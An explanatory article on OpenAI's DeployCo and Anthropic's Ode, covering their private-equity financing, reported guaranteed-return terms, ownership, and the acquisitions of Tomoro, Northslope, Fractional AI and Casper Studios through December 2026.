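# The OpenAI and Anthropic private-equity ventures and their purchases of AI services firms

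## What Reuters reported in May 2026

The OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo) and Ode with Anthropic (Ode) build artificial intelligence into the operations of other businesses. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, launched them in May 2026 with private equity firms and other investors. OpenAI and Anthropic are AI labs, which train the most capable AI models and sell access to them. DeployCo and Ode send engineers to customers, where they connect the labs' models to each customer's data and software and fit them to the way its staff work.

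Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic ventures in talks to buy AI services firms, sources say*, published on 5 May 2026, reported that both ventures were in talks to buy firms that already provided AI services, and that OpenAI's was in advanced stages on three deals. Anthropic had announced its venture the day before, and OpenAI announced its own six days after the story. Neither venture had its present name yet. OpenAI's was called "The Deployment Company", and Anthropic's had no name until July.

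### The terms

A private equity firm buys companies with its clients' money, changes how they run and later sells them. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investor guide *Private Equity Funds*, the firm usually pools its clients' money in a fund, which takes a controlling interest in a business. The firm then takes an active part in managing that business, called a portfolio company, to raise its value. This control also gives the firm a say in what software the company buys.

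A joint venture is a separate company that several parties fund and own together, though not necessarily as equals. Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* mentions an older one in a similar business, Avanade, which Microsoft and the consulting firm Accenture formed in 2000 to install Windows and other Microsoft products in large companies. Accenture eventually took control of Avanade, and Microsoft kept a minority stake. OpenAI owns most of DeployCo and controls it, but Cooley, the law firm that advised OpenAI, still calls it a joint venture in *OpenAI Forms New Joint Venture, OpenAI Deployment Company, and Acquires Tomoro* (2026).

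The ventures wanted to buy AI services firms, which earn money by building AI systems into other companies' operations but don't make the models themselves. The first one that DeployCo agreed to buy was Tomoro. *OpenAI creates new unit with $4 billion investment* (Kachwala and Vinn, 2026) reported that Tomoro was formed in 2023 in alliance with OpenAI and that its clients include Tesco and Virgin Atlantic. Tomoro would bring around 150 engineers and other specialists to DeployCo.

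A systems integrator, such as Accenture or Capgemini, connects software from many suppliers into one working system for a client. AI is only part of what these firms install, and their clients tend to be large. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) credits systems integrators with leading this work for the world's biggest enterprises. Anthropic aims its own venture at mid-sized organisations such as community banks and regional health systems, which it says lack the staff to build and run such systems. Integrators and AI services firms overlap. In March 2026, for example, Accenture completed its purchase of Faculty, a London company that helps corporate clients adopt AI.

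A forward deployed engineer (FDE) is an engineer who works inside a customer's organisation to build and adapt software for it. Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses, popularised the role. OpenAI (2026), in its announcement of DeployCo, set out how a typical job would go:

- The engineers first look for the places where AI could create the most value for the customer.
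- They and the customer's managers pick a small number of workflows to start with.
- Working inside the organisation, they design, build, test and deploy a system for each one, which means connecting OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools, controls and business processes.

Anthropic gave a more concrete example: a group of physician practices that loses hours of clinicians' time every day to documentation, medical coding and requests for insurers' approval. The venture's engineers would sit down with the clinicians and IT staff, find out where the time goes, and build tools that fit into existing software and routines. The clinicians have knowledge that the engineers and the model lack at the start, so the engineers cannot easily do the job remotely.

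Demand for such engineers rose steeply during 2026. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) cites figures from the labour-market data company Lightcast showing that job postings for the role between January and August were up more than 1,000% on the same months of 2025. The median advertised salary was above $188,000, against roughly $145,000 for a conventional software engineer. The increase in postings partly reflects a small starting number and a fashionable job title, but the difference in pay suggests that employers were short of people who could do the work. A lab trying to hire several hundred such engineers quickly had an obvious reason to consider buying firms that already employed them.

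### From the first talks to the launches

News of the two ventures came out over about two months, most of it at first through people who would not give their names.

- 11 March: the technology publication The Information reported that Anthropic was in talks with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. As Reuters' *Anthropic in talks with private equity firms on AI joint venture* relayed it, the venture would sell Anthropic's technology to companies that the investors backed, and would offer consulting on Palantir's model.
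- 16 March: Reuters' *OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say* (2026) named TPG, Advent International, Bain Capital and Brookfield as the firms in advanced talks with OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026) carried much the same news that day, also from unnamed people.
- 23 March: Vinn and Hu, writing for Reuters, reported that OpenAI was offering investors better terms than Anthropic was.
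- 4 May: Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs announced their venture. OpenAI had still announced nothing, and Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up enterprise push* (2026) had to rely on a Bloomberg report for its half of the story.
- 5 May: Reuters reported the talks to buy services firms.
- 11 May: OpenAI launched DeployCo and said that it had agreed to buy Tomoro.

The labs wanted more than money from private equity firms. Three people told Reuters in March that both labs were courting these firms because they control companies and influence how businesses budget for software and AI. The investors were worried about the companies they own. Axios pointed out that their portfolios are full of software companies that AI threatens, and that many of their other companies do not know how to use AI.

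Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's CEO of Applications, had already told Reuters in a March emailed statement that the company was building "a deployment arm" to work directly with businesses. Simo gave no details but said more would follow once OpenAI had settled them. Reuters and Axios reported in March that the ventures would sell the labs' products and help customers install them, but neither story mentioned buying other firms to do it. Axios reported that forward deployed engineers would staff OpenAI's venture, but not where so many of them would come from.

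### The report of 5 May and its sources

Reuters did not name its sources for anything new in the story because the information was private. "People familiar with the matter" described the talks and the three advanced deals, and five of them said the labs wanted to bring in hundreds of engineers and consultants. The sources also expected the two ventures to spend most of their capital on buying engineering services and consulting firms. OpenAI's venture was raising roughly $4 billion and Anthropic's $1.5 billion, so "most" would mean more than $2.7 billion if it applies to the combined sum. OpenAI and Anthropic both declined to comment.

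Reuters did not name any targets or give any prices. It attributed all three advanced deals to OpenAI's venture and gave no count for Anthropic's. It also did not break down the hundreds of engineers and consultants by venture.

The only person Reuters quoted by name was Jon Gray, the president of Blackstone, and his quotation does not confirm a plan to buy firms. It came from the previous day's joint press release, which Goldman Sachs (2026) also published, and said that the venture could ease a serious bottleneck "by expanding the number of highly skilled implementation partners". This describes the venture's general purpose and is consistent with either buying firms or recruiting engineers one at a time. Neither the press release nor Anthropic's own announcement mentioned acquisitions.

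Later events confirmed the main claim. On 11 May OpenAI wrote that DeployCo would use its initial investment "to scale operations and acquire firms", and it announced the Tomoro deal in the same text. *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (Axios, 2026) noted that Axios had reported earlier that DeployCo might buy teams of forward deployed engineers. *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (Millward, 2026) later reported that Anthropic's venture had bought the services firm Fractional AI before the end of May.

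Later events did not confirm all the details. One source had told Reuters that OpenAI's venture would launch "later this week", but it launched the following Monday. The three advanced deals are harder to check. OpenAI announced one on 11 May, and when DeployCo agreed to buy a firm called Northslope in July, Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) counted that as only its second acquisition. So at least one of the three either fell through or took more than two months to be announced. The claim that most of the money would go on acquisitions still rested on the unnamed sources after both ventures had launched, because OpenAI named two uses for DeployCo's capital but did not say how it would split the money between them.

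### Software that needs consultants

Reuters also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were raising billions of dollars to hire consultants and engineers, even though people often present AI for companies as a high-margin software business that could make consultants unnecessary.

This matters to investors because it affects profit margins. Once a company has written a piece of software, selling it to another customer costs little, so a large share of each extra sale can be profit. AI models cost more to run than ordinary software, but the same system can still serve many customers, whereas an engineer can serve only one in a given week. If every new customer needs a team on site for months, revenue can grow only about as fast as the payroll.

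A model arrives without access to a company's records or a connection to its systems, so engineers have to supply both. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and OpenAI establish joint ventures on Wall Street* (2026) quotes Marc Nachmann of Goldman Sachs, who told CNBC, "Having the model alone doesn't change your workflows or how you operate." The work continues after installation. The founders of Anthropic's venture wrote in their press release that Claude's capabilities change monthly or even weekly, and that the systems companies build on it have to change too.

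Nachmann maintained that the venture would not act like a traditional consulting firm, because its engineers would work inside the customer's own teams. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, disagreed and told SiliconANGLE that both ventures looked very much like consultancies. Mueller's description is more accurate, since consultants also work on clients' premises and redesign how clients operate. The ventures could still differ from consultancies in how much of one job they can reuse in the next. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* reported that Anthropic's existing team for helping customers could grow only so far, and that the venture was meant to develop deployment "templates" that could be copied from one company to another. Unless every company turns out to need its own solution, which would leave the labs running consultancies, each new customer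 will need less labour than the last and the business will come to look more like software.

Some people attribute the purchases to a shortage of engineers who can make AI useful to a business. Others think the labs mainly want to secure the investors' portfolio companies as customers. People also disagree about whether the labs will take work from consultancies and IT services firms or keep them as partners, whether the ventures can grow and make money, and whether it is wise for a customer to rely on one lab.

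## Who owns the two ventures and how they are financed

OpenAI controls DeployCo and has reportedly promised the venture's outside investors a minimum return. Anthropic is one of several founding investors in Ode, a separate company, and reportedly made no such promise. OpenAI disclosed its majority ownership and the size of the first investment but no valuation, and Anthropic disclosed no amounts. Most of the other terms come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

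| Term | DeployCo | Ode |
|---|---|---|
| Control | OpenAI (announced) | Standalone company, no controlling owner named (announced) |
| Money committed | More than $4 billion (announced) | $1.5 billion (reported) |
| Investors besides the lab | 19, led by TPG (announced) | Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, Goldman Sachs and a wider group (announced) |
| The lab's own money | $500 million, with an option to add $1 billion (reported) | About $300 million (reported) |
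| Valuation | $10 billion before the investment, about $14 billion after (reported) | Not public |
| Shares offered to investors | Preferred equity (reported) | Common equity (reported) |
| Extra votes for the lab | Yes (reported) | Not public |
| Guaranteed return | 17.5% a year for five years (reported) | None (reported) |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes, at a level that is not public (reported) | Not public |

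### DeployCo's investors and its price

OpenAI formed DeployCo with 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators. TPG leads the group, and Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield are co-lead founding partners. The other founding partners are B Capital, the Spanish bank BBVA, Emergence Capital, Goanna, Goldman Sachs, SoftBank Corp., Warburg Pincus and WCAS. The consultancies Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey also invested. OpenAI named only these 15 of the 19. One of the other four may be Dragoneer Investment Group. *OpenAI Reportedly Secures Over $4 Billion For New Joint Venture* (Chowdhry, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists it among the backers.

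DeployCo was reportedly valued at $10 billion before the new investment (its pre-money valuation). Adding the $4 billion investment gives the $14 billion in Axios's headline, so the two figures describe the same deal. If the $4 billion had bought ordinary shares at that price, the outside investors would own about 29% (4/14) of the company, and OpenAI could own up to 71%. OpenAI has confirmed only that it holds a majority.

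OpenAI reportedly put in little cash. In April, Quartz, citing the Financial Times, reported its contribution as $500 million initially, with an option to add $1 billion later. The initial amount is 5% of DeployCo's $10 billion valuation. DeployCo had not yet launched, so investors were presumably paying for what else OpenAI would bring, such as its models, name and engineers. Some of OpenAI's forward deployed engineers are joining DeployCo on temporary loan, according to Zhao's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report from July. Zhao still put DeployCo's funding at $4 billion and said OpenAI would keep control.

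Quartz also reported that OpenAI would keep super-voting shares, which carry more votes each than other shares. OpenAI has little need for the extra votes while it owns a majority of DeployCo, but they could help it keep control if DeployCo issued new shares, for instance to raise money or pay for acquisitions, and its stake fell below half.

The lead investors may have some say as well. In March, people familiar with the plans told Reuters that TPG, Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield would get board seats, though nothing was final. Vinn and Hu reported a week later that many of the other firms in talks with the two labs would probably take smaller stakes without a seat. Some private equity investors doubted that such stakes were worth having. They argued that large firms could already deal directly with OpenAI and Anthropic without investing, and that any real gain would probably depend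 on terms only the lead partners could get.

Thoma Bravo, which specialises in buying software companies, stayed out of both ventures. Its managing partner, Orlando Bravo, had questioned how profitable they would be in the long run. A guaranteed return shifts much of the risk of low profits from an investor to the company that gives the guarantee.

### The guaranteed return

On 23 March, Vinn and Hu reported, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI was offering investors a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% on preferred equity. That rate was significantly higher than such shares usually pay. A company that guarantees a minimum return promises to cover the shortfall if investors earn less than a set percentage a year. Holders of preferred equity are paid before ordinary shareholders.

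The Financial Times then reported, according to an April Quartz article, that the 17.5% was an annual rate and would run for five years. On the day DeployCo launched, Axios wrote that investors had a guaranteed minimum of 17.5% and a cap on their profits, and noted that OpenAI's announcement did not mention these terms.

The guarantee probably exists, because three news organisations published the same figure over seven weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) treated a Yahoo Finance story, which cited Reuters, as settling the matter. But that story adds no evidence, because Reuters could not independently confirm the Financial Times report on the guarantee and the super-voting shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture*.

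The size of the promise depends on whether the 17.5% compounds, meaning that each year's return earns a return in later years. Suppose the guarantee covers $4 billion and the investors pay it all in at the start.

- With compounding, they are due $4 billion × 1.175⁵ after five years, which is about $8.96 billion.
- Without compounding, each year adds 17.5% of the original $4 billion, or $700 million. After five years they are due $4 billion + (5 × $700 million) = $7.5 billion.

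The press reports give the rate but not the method, which is not public. The two results differ by almost $1.5 billion.

Private equity firms normally measure their returns as a compound annual rate, which makes a single payment of $7.5 billion at the end of five years less likely. That payment would return only about 13.4% a year. To record 17.5%, the investors would need either a compounding return or the $700 million in cash every year, which they could invest elsewhere.

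It is also unclear how much money the guarantee covers. In the account Quartz relayed, the five firms that supplied the $4 billion and received the guarantee were TPG, Bain Capital, Advent, Brookfield and Goanna. The final group had 19 members, and it is not public whether all of them, including the consultancies, got the same terms.

The compounded total also depends on when the investors pay. The Next Web described the $4 billion as arriving over five years, whereas OpenAI wrote that DeployCo would launch with more than $4 billion of initial investment. If the investors paid half at the start and half two years later, the total at the end of the fifth year would be about $7.7 billion instead of $8.96 billion.

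### Why the guarantee resembles a loan

An ordinary shareholder's return depends on what the company turns out to be worth, while a lender is owed a fixed sum plus interest, however well the borrower does. DeployCo's investors have a minimum and a maximum return, so the success of the business affects what they earn only between those two points. If the maximum were the same as the 17.5% minimum, they would earn what a lender at that rate would. Axios did not give the maximum, so it is unknown how close the deal comes to a loan. The Next Web likened the investment to a fixed-yield instrument that private equity firms could assess as they would a credit fund, which makes loans. It also expected regulators to eventually examine an arrangement so close to debt.

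The guarantee could cost OpenAI money even if DeployCo grows. For a 29% ordinary stake to be worth $8.96 billion after five years, DeployCo would have to be worth about $31.4 billion, more than twice its value at launch. Below that level, the investors are due more than ordinary shares would have given them, and OpenAI could have to cover the difference.

Vinn and Hu reported that the investors would be paid before the other partners in the venture, so any shortfall would come first out of OpenAI's share of DeployCo. If DeployCo were not worth enough to pay the investors, OpenAI would have to use its own funds. The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* also described OpenAI as absorbing any shortfall.

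The following calculation shows how this could work for three possible values of DeployCo. It assumes that the return compounds on the full $4 billion, that nobody invests more, that DeployCo has no debts and that the investors could otherwise have held 29% of the company in ordinary shares.

| DeployCo's value after five years | Value of a 29% ordinary stake | Guaranteed sum | Effect on OpenAI |
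|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $11.4 billion | $8.96 billion | The guarantee costs it nothing |
| $20 billion | $5.7 billion | $8.96 billion | It gives up about $3.2 billion of its share of DeployCo |
| $5 billion | $1.4 billion | $8.96 billion | It loses its whole share of DeployCo and pays about $4 billion from its own funds |

A cap on the financial investors' payout can leave them with less than ordinary shares would if DeployCo is very successful. If DeployCo were worth $40 billion, any cap below $11.4 billion would have this effect, and OpenAI would keep the difference. OpenAI has accepted most of the risk of failure in exchange for most of the gain from a very large success. The Next Web argued instead that the investors would take more from a spectacular success than a traditional structure would have allowed.

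The guarantee is worth something only if OpenAI can pay, and it probably can. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a November funding round that would by itself cover the $8.96 billion. With that much money available from investors, OpenAI had little need to raise $4 billion on such expensive terms, which is one reason to think it also wanted access to the private equity firms' companies. The investors still carry some risk, because they are most likely to need the guarantee if businesses turn out to have little use for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI would then be short of money too.

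### Ode's investors and their shares

Besides Ode's four founders, Anthropic named General Atlantic, Leonard Green, Apollo, Sequoia Capital and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC among the backers. Reuters reported that the private equity firm Permira was in talks in March, but Anthropic did not name it as an investor.

Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman were each investing around $300 million, and Goldman Sachs $150 million, according to Wall Street Journal figures relayed in *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026). The Journal's sources were people familiar with the matter, according to Stocktwits' *IPO-Bound Anthropic Is Reportedly Teaming Up With Blackstone, Goldman Sachs*. The four contributions total about $1.05 billion, which leaves about $450 million of the $1.5 billion for the other investors.

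Ode's investors committed $1.5 billion, though Ode may not have received all of it at once. *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) called Ode a $1.5 billion firm, which readers could easily mistake for a valuation. The comparable figure for DeployCo is its $4 billion, not its $10 billion or $14 billion.

That total does not seem to have changed since. Millward gave the same figure in August, and Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), a French news summary written by AI agents, repeated it in November.

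If every dollar bought the same size of stake, Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman would each own 20%, Goldman Sachs 10% and the other investors the remaining 30%. No investor could then outvote all the others, though a contract could give one of them special rights. Anthropic may have received a larger share, because it contributes more than cash. In their joint press release, which GIC (2026) also published, the founders described Ode as a standalone entity with Anthropic's engineering and partnership resources inside its team, but did not name a controlling owner.

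Ode's investors also seem to have less protection than DeployCo's. One person told Reuters in March that Anthropic was offering common equity, which gives holders no priority over other owners. The sources who described OpenAI's 17.5% return to Vinn and Hu said that Anthropic was not offering one like it. Both reports date from the negotiations, and the final terms are not public. If Anthropic did not change its offer, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman could lose everything they put in, as Anthropic could. Firms of this size could bear that loss. Hellman & Friedman had more than $115 billion under management at the end of 2025.

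OpenAI could therefore lose far more than Anthropic. If Ode failed completely, Anthropic would lose about $300 million and the time of the staff it had lent. If DeployCo became worthless, OpenAI would lose its $500 million and could owe up to $8.96 billion more, for a maximum total of roughly 30 times Anthropic's $300 million.

Ownership also affects how the ventures appear in the labs' accounts. Two people told Vinn and Hu that a joint venture could absorb the high upfront cost of sending engineers to customers, easing the pressure on the labs' costs before they went public. This works better for a lab that does not control its venture, because a company normally has to include all the revenue and costs of a business it controls in its own results. The outside investment helps OpenAI pay DeployCo's engineers, but their salaries would still count among OpenAI's costs. A company with a 20%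 stake and no control normally records only its share of the profit or loss. If Anthropic is in that position, most of any early losses at Ode would stay out of its results.

### Goldman Sachs and other investors with ties to both labs

Goldman Sachs is the only backer of both ventures, as Axios pointed out when DeployCo launched. Its reported $150 million investment in Ode is a tenth of that venture's capital. The size of its investment in DeployCo is not public, and Goldman was not among the four firms that Reuters expected to have seats on DeployCo's board.

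Some of the money may belong to Goldman's clients. In the press release that GIC published, Marc Nachmann, who heads Goldman's asset and wealth management business, called Ode "a compelling investment opportunity for our clients". He also said Ode could help the business's portfolio companies adopt AI. Goldman could thus have an interest in Ode both as an investor and through companies that buy its services.

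Goldman also has a part in Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. When Anthropic filed the registration document, called an S-1, on 26 October, Anthropic (2026) told investors that they would be able to get the preliminary prospectus from Goldman Sachs or Morgan Stanley. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Goldman first among the banks at the foot of its cover. Banks listed there usually underwrite the sale, which means they buy the shares from the company at a discount and resell them. If Goldman does so, it will be selling shares in Anthropic while owning part of a company that Anthropic's main rival controls.

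Goldman backs both ventures, so it can profit whichever lab wins more business customers. This also means each venture has an investor with a reason to want the other to do well. Banks normally separate the staff who manage investments from those who handle share sales, which limits the conflict, but it is not public how much either venture tells Goldman about its customers and plans.

Other investors have ties to both labs that do not appear in the lists of the ventures' backers. Brookfield is a co-lead partner in DeployCo, but Anthropic also named it as a significant investor in the lab's Series H funding round. Blackstone invested in that round too, and GIC co-led it, so both own shares in Anthropic as well as in Ode. They could gain from an Ode project that made Ode little money if the customer went on to pay Anthropic for heavy use of Claude.

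## The firms the ventures have bought

By early December 2026 DeployCo and Ode had announced two purchases each. DeployCo agreed to buy Tomoro in May and Northslope in July, and Ode bought Fractional AI in May and Casper Studios in August. The oldest of the four firms dates from 2022, and each firm's main asset was a team with experience installing AI systems for businesses. Neither venture has disclosed any of the prices.

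### Tomoro

On 11 May, OpenAI announced the sale of Tomoro, a British consulting and engineering firm. Tomoro's staff already knew OpenAI's models through the firm's alliance with the lab.

OpenAI said it would gain roughly 150 forward deployed engineers and "deployment specialists" from Tomoro, but did not say how many of each. Tomoro's clients included Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and Supercell, a Finnish maker of mobile games. Its work for such companies involves systems that run in real time in essential parts of the business. OpenAI did not describe any of these systems or give results for them, nor did it name Tomoro's founders or explain what they would do at DeployCo.

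The deal let DeployCo start work without first recruiting a staff. According to Zhao, Colin Jarvis, who runs OpenAI's own programme of forward deployed engineers, explained that a team usually places between one and five engineers with a customer, for anything from a few months to several years. At five per customer, 150 people could serve 30 customers at a time. But Tomoro's staff already had clients, so only some would have been free to take on new ones.

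The deal could not close at once, because it depended on regulators' approval and other customary conditions. OpenAI expected to meet these "in the coming months". It has not announced a closing date, and the best evidence that the deal closed comes from the lawyers who worked on it:

- Travers Smith, which advised Tomoro, wrote its notice while the closing conditions still applied. Its team included specialists in merger control and foreign investment.
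- Slaughter and May, which advised OpenAI on the UK competition and foreign investment aspects, wrote that the acquisition "brought" about 150 people into DeployCo.

DeployCo probably owns Tomoro by now. Slaughter and May's undated notice describes the deal in the past tense, which a law firm would not normally do if the deal might still fail. Neither law firm named a regulator that had reviewed or cleared the purchase. The foreign investment work probably concerned the UK's National Security and Investment Act, which requires government approval before some purchases of companies that develop AI can close.

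Travers Smith also advised on share option schemes, which suggests that some of Tomoro's employees had the right to buy shares in the firm. OpenAI would have had to buy out these options or replace them. Offering its own shares would have given the engineers a reason to stay, which matters in this kind of purchase because they can resign and take their skills elsewhere. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it offered them shares.

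### Northslope

DeployCo's agreement to buy Northslope became public on 8 July, when OpenAI told Axios about it. Former Palantir employees founded Northslope in 2024, and one of them, Bill Ward, runs it. In a joint press release with Palantir in December 2025, Northslope listed its main offices as New York, London and Denver. The two companies did not name any clients in the release, but they shared customers in healthcare, energy, manufacturing, financial services and national security.

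Until the sale, Northslope's business depended on Palantir. It built applications on three Palantir products: Foundry, which brings together a company's data; AIP, which connects AI models to that data; and Gotham, which serves mainly military and intelligence users. Northslope called itself "Palantir-native", and Palantir had just made it the first member of an elite group of partners. Ted Mabrey, who runs Palantir's commercial business, said Northslope's growth put it "in a category of their own".

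DeployCo gained engineers who had learned forward-deployed engineering at Palantir, which popularised the role. Northslope's software is harder to value because customers who use it also need Palantir's products.

Ward had argued in December that "Ontology-first AI is the only option" for companies that want to lead their industries. Palantir uses "ontology" to mean a model of a business that links its data to real things and actions, such as an aircraft and its next repair. Customers can run OpenAI's models inside Palantir's software, so Northslope could in principle keep using Palantir's products, but DeployCo would then be helping to sell another company's platform. If Northslope stopped using them, DeployCo would keep the engineers but could lose much of the business they had built. Neither company has said publicly which it intends.

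Northslope's headcount is not public, and press accounts disagree about it. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, wrote that Northslope would add hundreds of forward deployed engineers. Dina's source was Axios, which had written that the deal would bring DeployCo's own total into the hundreds. Zhao, summarising the Wall Street Journal, also gave "hundreds" as the total after the purchase. Axios and the Journal are more likely to be right, since Dina seems to have misread Axios.

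A later report in The Information gives a rough minimum for Northslope's size. According to a summary in The State of AI, the firms DeployCo had acquired employed hundreds of consultants. If "hundreds" means at least 200 and Tomoro had 150, Northslope had at least 50. This estimate is better than one based on DeployCo's total headcount, which could include engineers on loan from OpenAI, but it depends on one loosely used word in a secondhand account.

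It is also unclear whether DeployCo owns Northslope yet. The agreement still needed regulators' approval in July, and neither company appears to have announced a closing since. Some accounts from that month said DeployCo had already bought Northslope, but that was probably loose wording, because the companies had only just agreed to the deal.

### Fractional AI

Anthropic's venture bought Fractional AI before the venture had a name. *The AI-Native Enterprise Services Firm Backed by Anthropic* (2026), a press release of 21 May on Blackstone's website, announced a completed acquisition and mentioned no pending approvals. Ode's owners later also dated the purchase to May. The terms are not public.

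Chris Taylor, Eddie Siegel and Travis May founded Fractional AI in San Francisco in 2024. The three had worked together at LiveRamp, a company that connects businesses' data, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026). Their firm helped clients decide where to use AI, choose the technology and build the systems.

The venture's investors had already been customers of the firm. Rodney Zemmel, who heads the team at Blackstone that works with its portfolio companies, said Fractional AI had done work across the portfolio. Tarim Wasim, a partner at Hellman & Friedman, said it had been a success in his firm's portfolio. Both had reason to praise a company they were helping to buy, and neither gave any results. But they had been able to watch its engineers at work, which is a better test of a services firm than its sales material.

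Fractional AI's managers now run Ode, the company that bought their firm. When Hellman & Friedman (2026) and the other founders introduced the Ode name on 15 July, Taylor became chief executive and Siegel chief technology officer, the jobs they had held at Fractional AI. The founders described engineers from Anthropic and Fractional AI's staff as Ode's "operational core". The July announcement did not mention Travis May.

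DeployCo's chief technology officer, Arnaud Fournier, by contrast, came from OpenAI. According to Zhao, he had spent four years there leading a team of more than 100 forward deployed engineers. DeployCo could therefore draw on OpenAI's existing organisation when it bought Tomoro, whereas Anthropic's venture needed Fractional AI to supply much of its management as well as its engineers.

Fractional AI also ended an eleven-month partnership with OpenAI when its purchase closed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s enterprise venture has bought its second consultancy in four months*. The partnership would have begun around June 2025. The Next Web did not explain what it involved, so it is hard to judge how much OpenAI lost. It was probably less than OpenAI had gained ten days earlier by agreeing to buy Tomoro, which was very likely the larger firm.

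Fractional AI's engineers could still use OpenAI's models after the partnership ended. The Next Web described Ode's approach as "Claude-first", with rival models used where Anthropic's do not fit. A client with a system built on an OpenAI model would not necessarily have to replace it. But Fractional AI, which had been free to work with either lab, now had a reason to recommend Claude because it belonged to a company that Anthropic had helped to found.

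Ode's founders did not disclose how many people worked at Fractional AI. The Next Web reported that Ode had roughly 100 engineers before it bought its next firm. That figure would have included engineers from Anthropic and anyone Ode had hired since May, so fewer than 100 probably came from Fractional AI.

### Casper Studios

Ode announced the purchase of Casper Studios on 20 August, the day PYMNTS published *Anthropic-Backed Ode Acquires Casper Studios to Expand Corporate AI Deployments* (2026). Casper is by far the smallest of the four firms whose size is known or can be estimated. The State of AI, summarising The Information, put Casper's staff at about a dozen technical consultants and listed Netflix, Pepsi, private equity firms and hedge funds among its clients.

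Jay Singh, Casper's chief executive, founded the company in 2022 after about six years at LinkedIn, according to Millward. Casper had also made a browser extension that summarises web pages and an app that turns spoken thoughts into podcasts. The State of AI said the firm came without proprietary technology, which overlooks these two products. They have little to do with Ode's business, though, and The State of AI was probably right that Ode wanted Casper's people.

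Ode said that it builds custom systems for a client's hardest problems, while Casper sets up Anthropic's existing products so that more of the client's staff can use them. Casper's work includes writing "skills", which are packaged instructions that Claude can load for a particular task, and setting up "connectors", which let Claude use other software, such as a company's email or customer records. Taylor told The Information that Anthropic's own tools could meet many of the needs of large companies. If so, Ode can configure those tools for some jobs and save its custom engineering for the rest.

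The two firms had already worked together several times. Ode named one shared client, the operational intelligence platform provider Sphera, and claimed a 70% reduction in bottlenecks from time-consuming tasks there. This is weak evidence for the purchase because The Next Web attributed the reduction to a tool Ode had built itself, while Casper separately automated work in customer support, consulting and project planning. Ode also gave no baseline, so readers can't tell how much time or money the 70% represents.

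A more practical reason to combine the firms was that both had built their Sphera systems in the same setup of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Each team could use the other's work without adapting it. If this holds on other projects, Ode will spend less time integrating Casper's staff than it would with a firm that used different tools.

Casper was also already an Anthropic partner, and had announced in June that it had reached the "Select" level among services firms in the Claude Partner Network. Ode did not take the firm from a competitor, as Anthropic's venture had done with Fractional AI. Casper's consultants would now work for Ode and serve the clients that Ode chose.

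The Next Web wrote that Ode had not said whether Casper's staff would join it. But Millward, quoting a statement by Taylor, reported that Singh and other members of the company were joining. It is not clear whether that includes all the staff.

The purchase appears to have closed in August. Millward and The Next Web reported that Ode had bought the firm, and neither mentioned outstanding approvals. A week later, Casper's lawyers published *MoFo Advises Casper Studios on Acquisition by Ode with Anthropic* (2026), which mentions no conditions. Ode did not disclose the price or whether it paid in cash, shares or both.

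The Next Web called the Casper deal the venture's second acquisition since May, while Hornstein, in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*, called it the first since the venture's July launch. Both are correct, because the venture bought Fractional AI in May and took the name Ode in July. The count from May better shows how far Ode has grown by buying firms, because it includes Fractional AI, the larger purchase.

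### The third advanced deal and other news since August

Neither venture appears to have announced another purchase between the Casper deal and early December. In October, *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic and the private equity firm Hg were setting up a consultancy with hubs in London and Berlin. This would be a new company separate from Ode, rather than a purchase by either existing venture.

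DeployCo has announced only two purchases so far, though Reuters reported three advanced deals in May. Tomoro was almost certainly one of the three. Northslope may have been another, but its purchase wasn't announced for nine weeks, and DeployCo could have started those talks after the Reuters report.

At least one advanced deal has gone unannounced for seven months. The simplest explanation is that the talks failed, as they often do even at a late stage. DeployCo could also have completed a small purchase quietly, because private companies generally don't have to announce one. Reuters attributed all three deals to OpenAI's side, so its sources probably weren't reaching that total by counting Fractional AI, which Anthropic's venture bought 16 days after the story.

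### Comparison with the Reuters report

The table gives the main facts about each firm. "Probably" marks an estimate from the figures above.

| Firm | Buyer | Founded | People | Announced | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomoro | DeployCo | 2023 | About 150 | 11 May | Probably, date not public |
| Fractional AI | Ode | 2024 | Probably fewer than 100 | 21 May | May |
| Northslope | DeployCo | 2024 | Probably at least 50 | 8 July | No closing announced |
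| Casper Studios | Ode | 2022 | About 12 | 20 August | Probably in August |

Reuters' sources said the labs would bring in hundreds of engineers and consultants, which is right if Northslope is counted. Tomoro, Northslope and Casper together had at least about 210 people, not counting Fractional AI's staff. Without Northslope, whose sale may not have closed, the total is between about 160 and 260.

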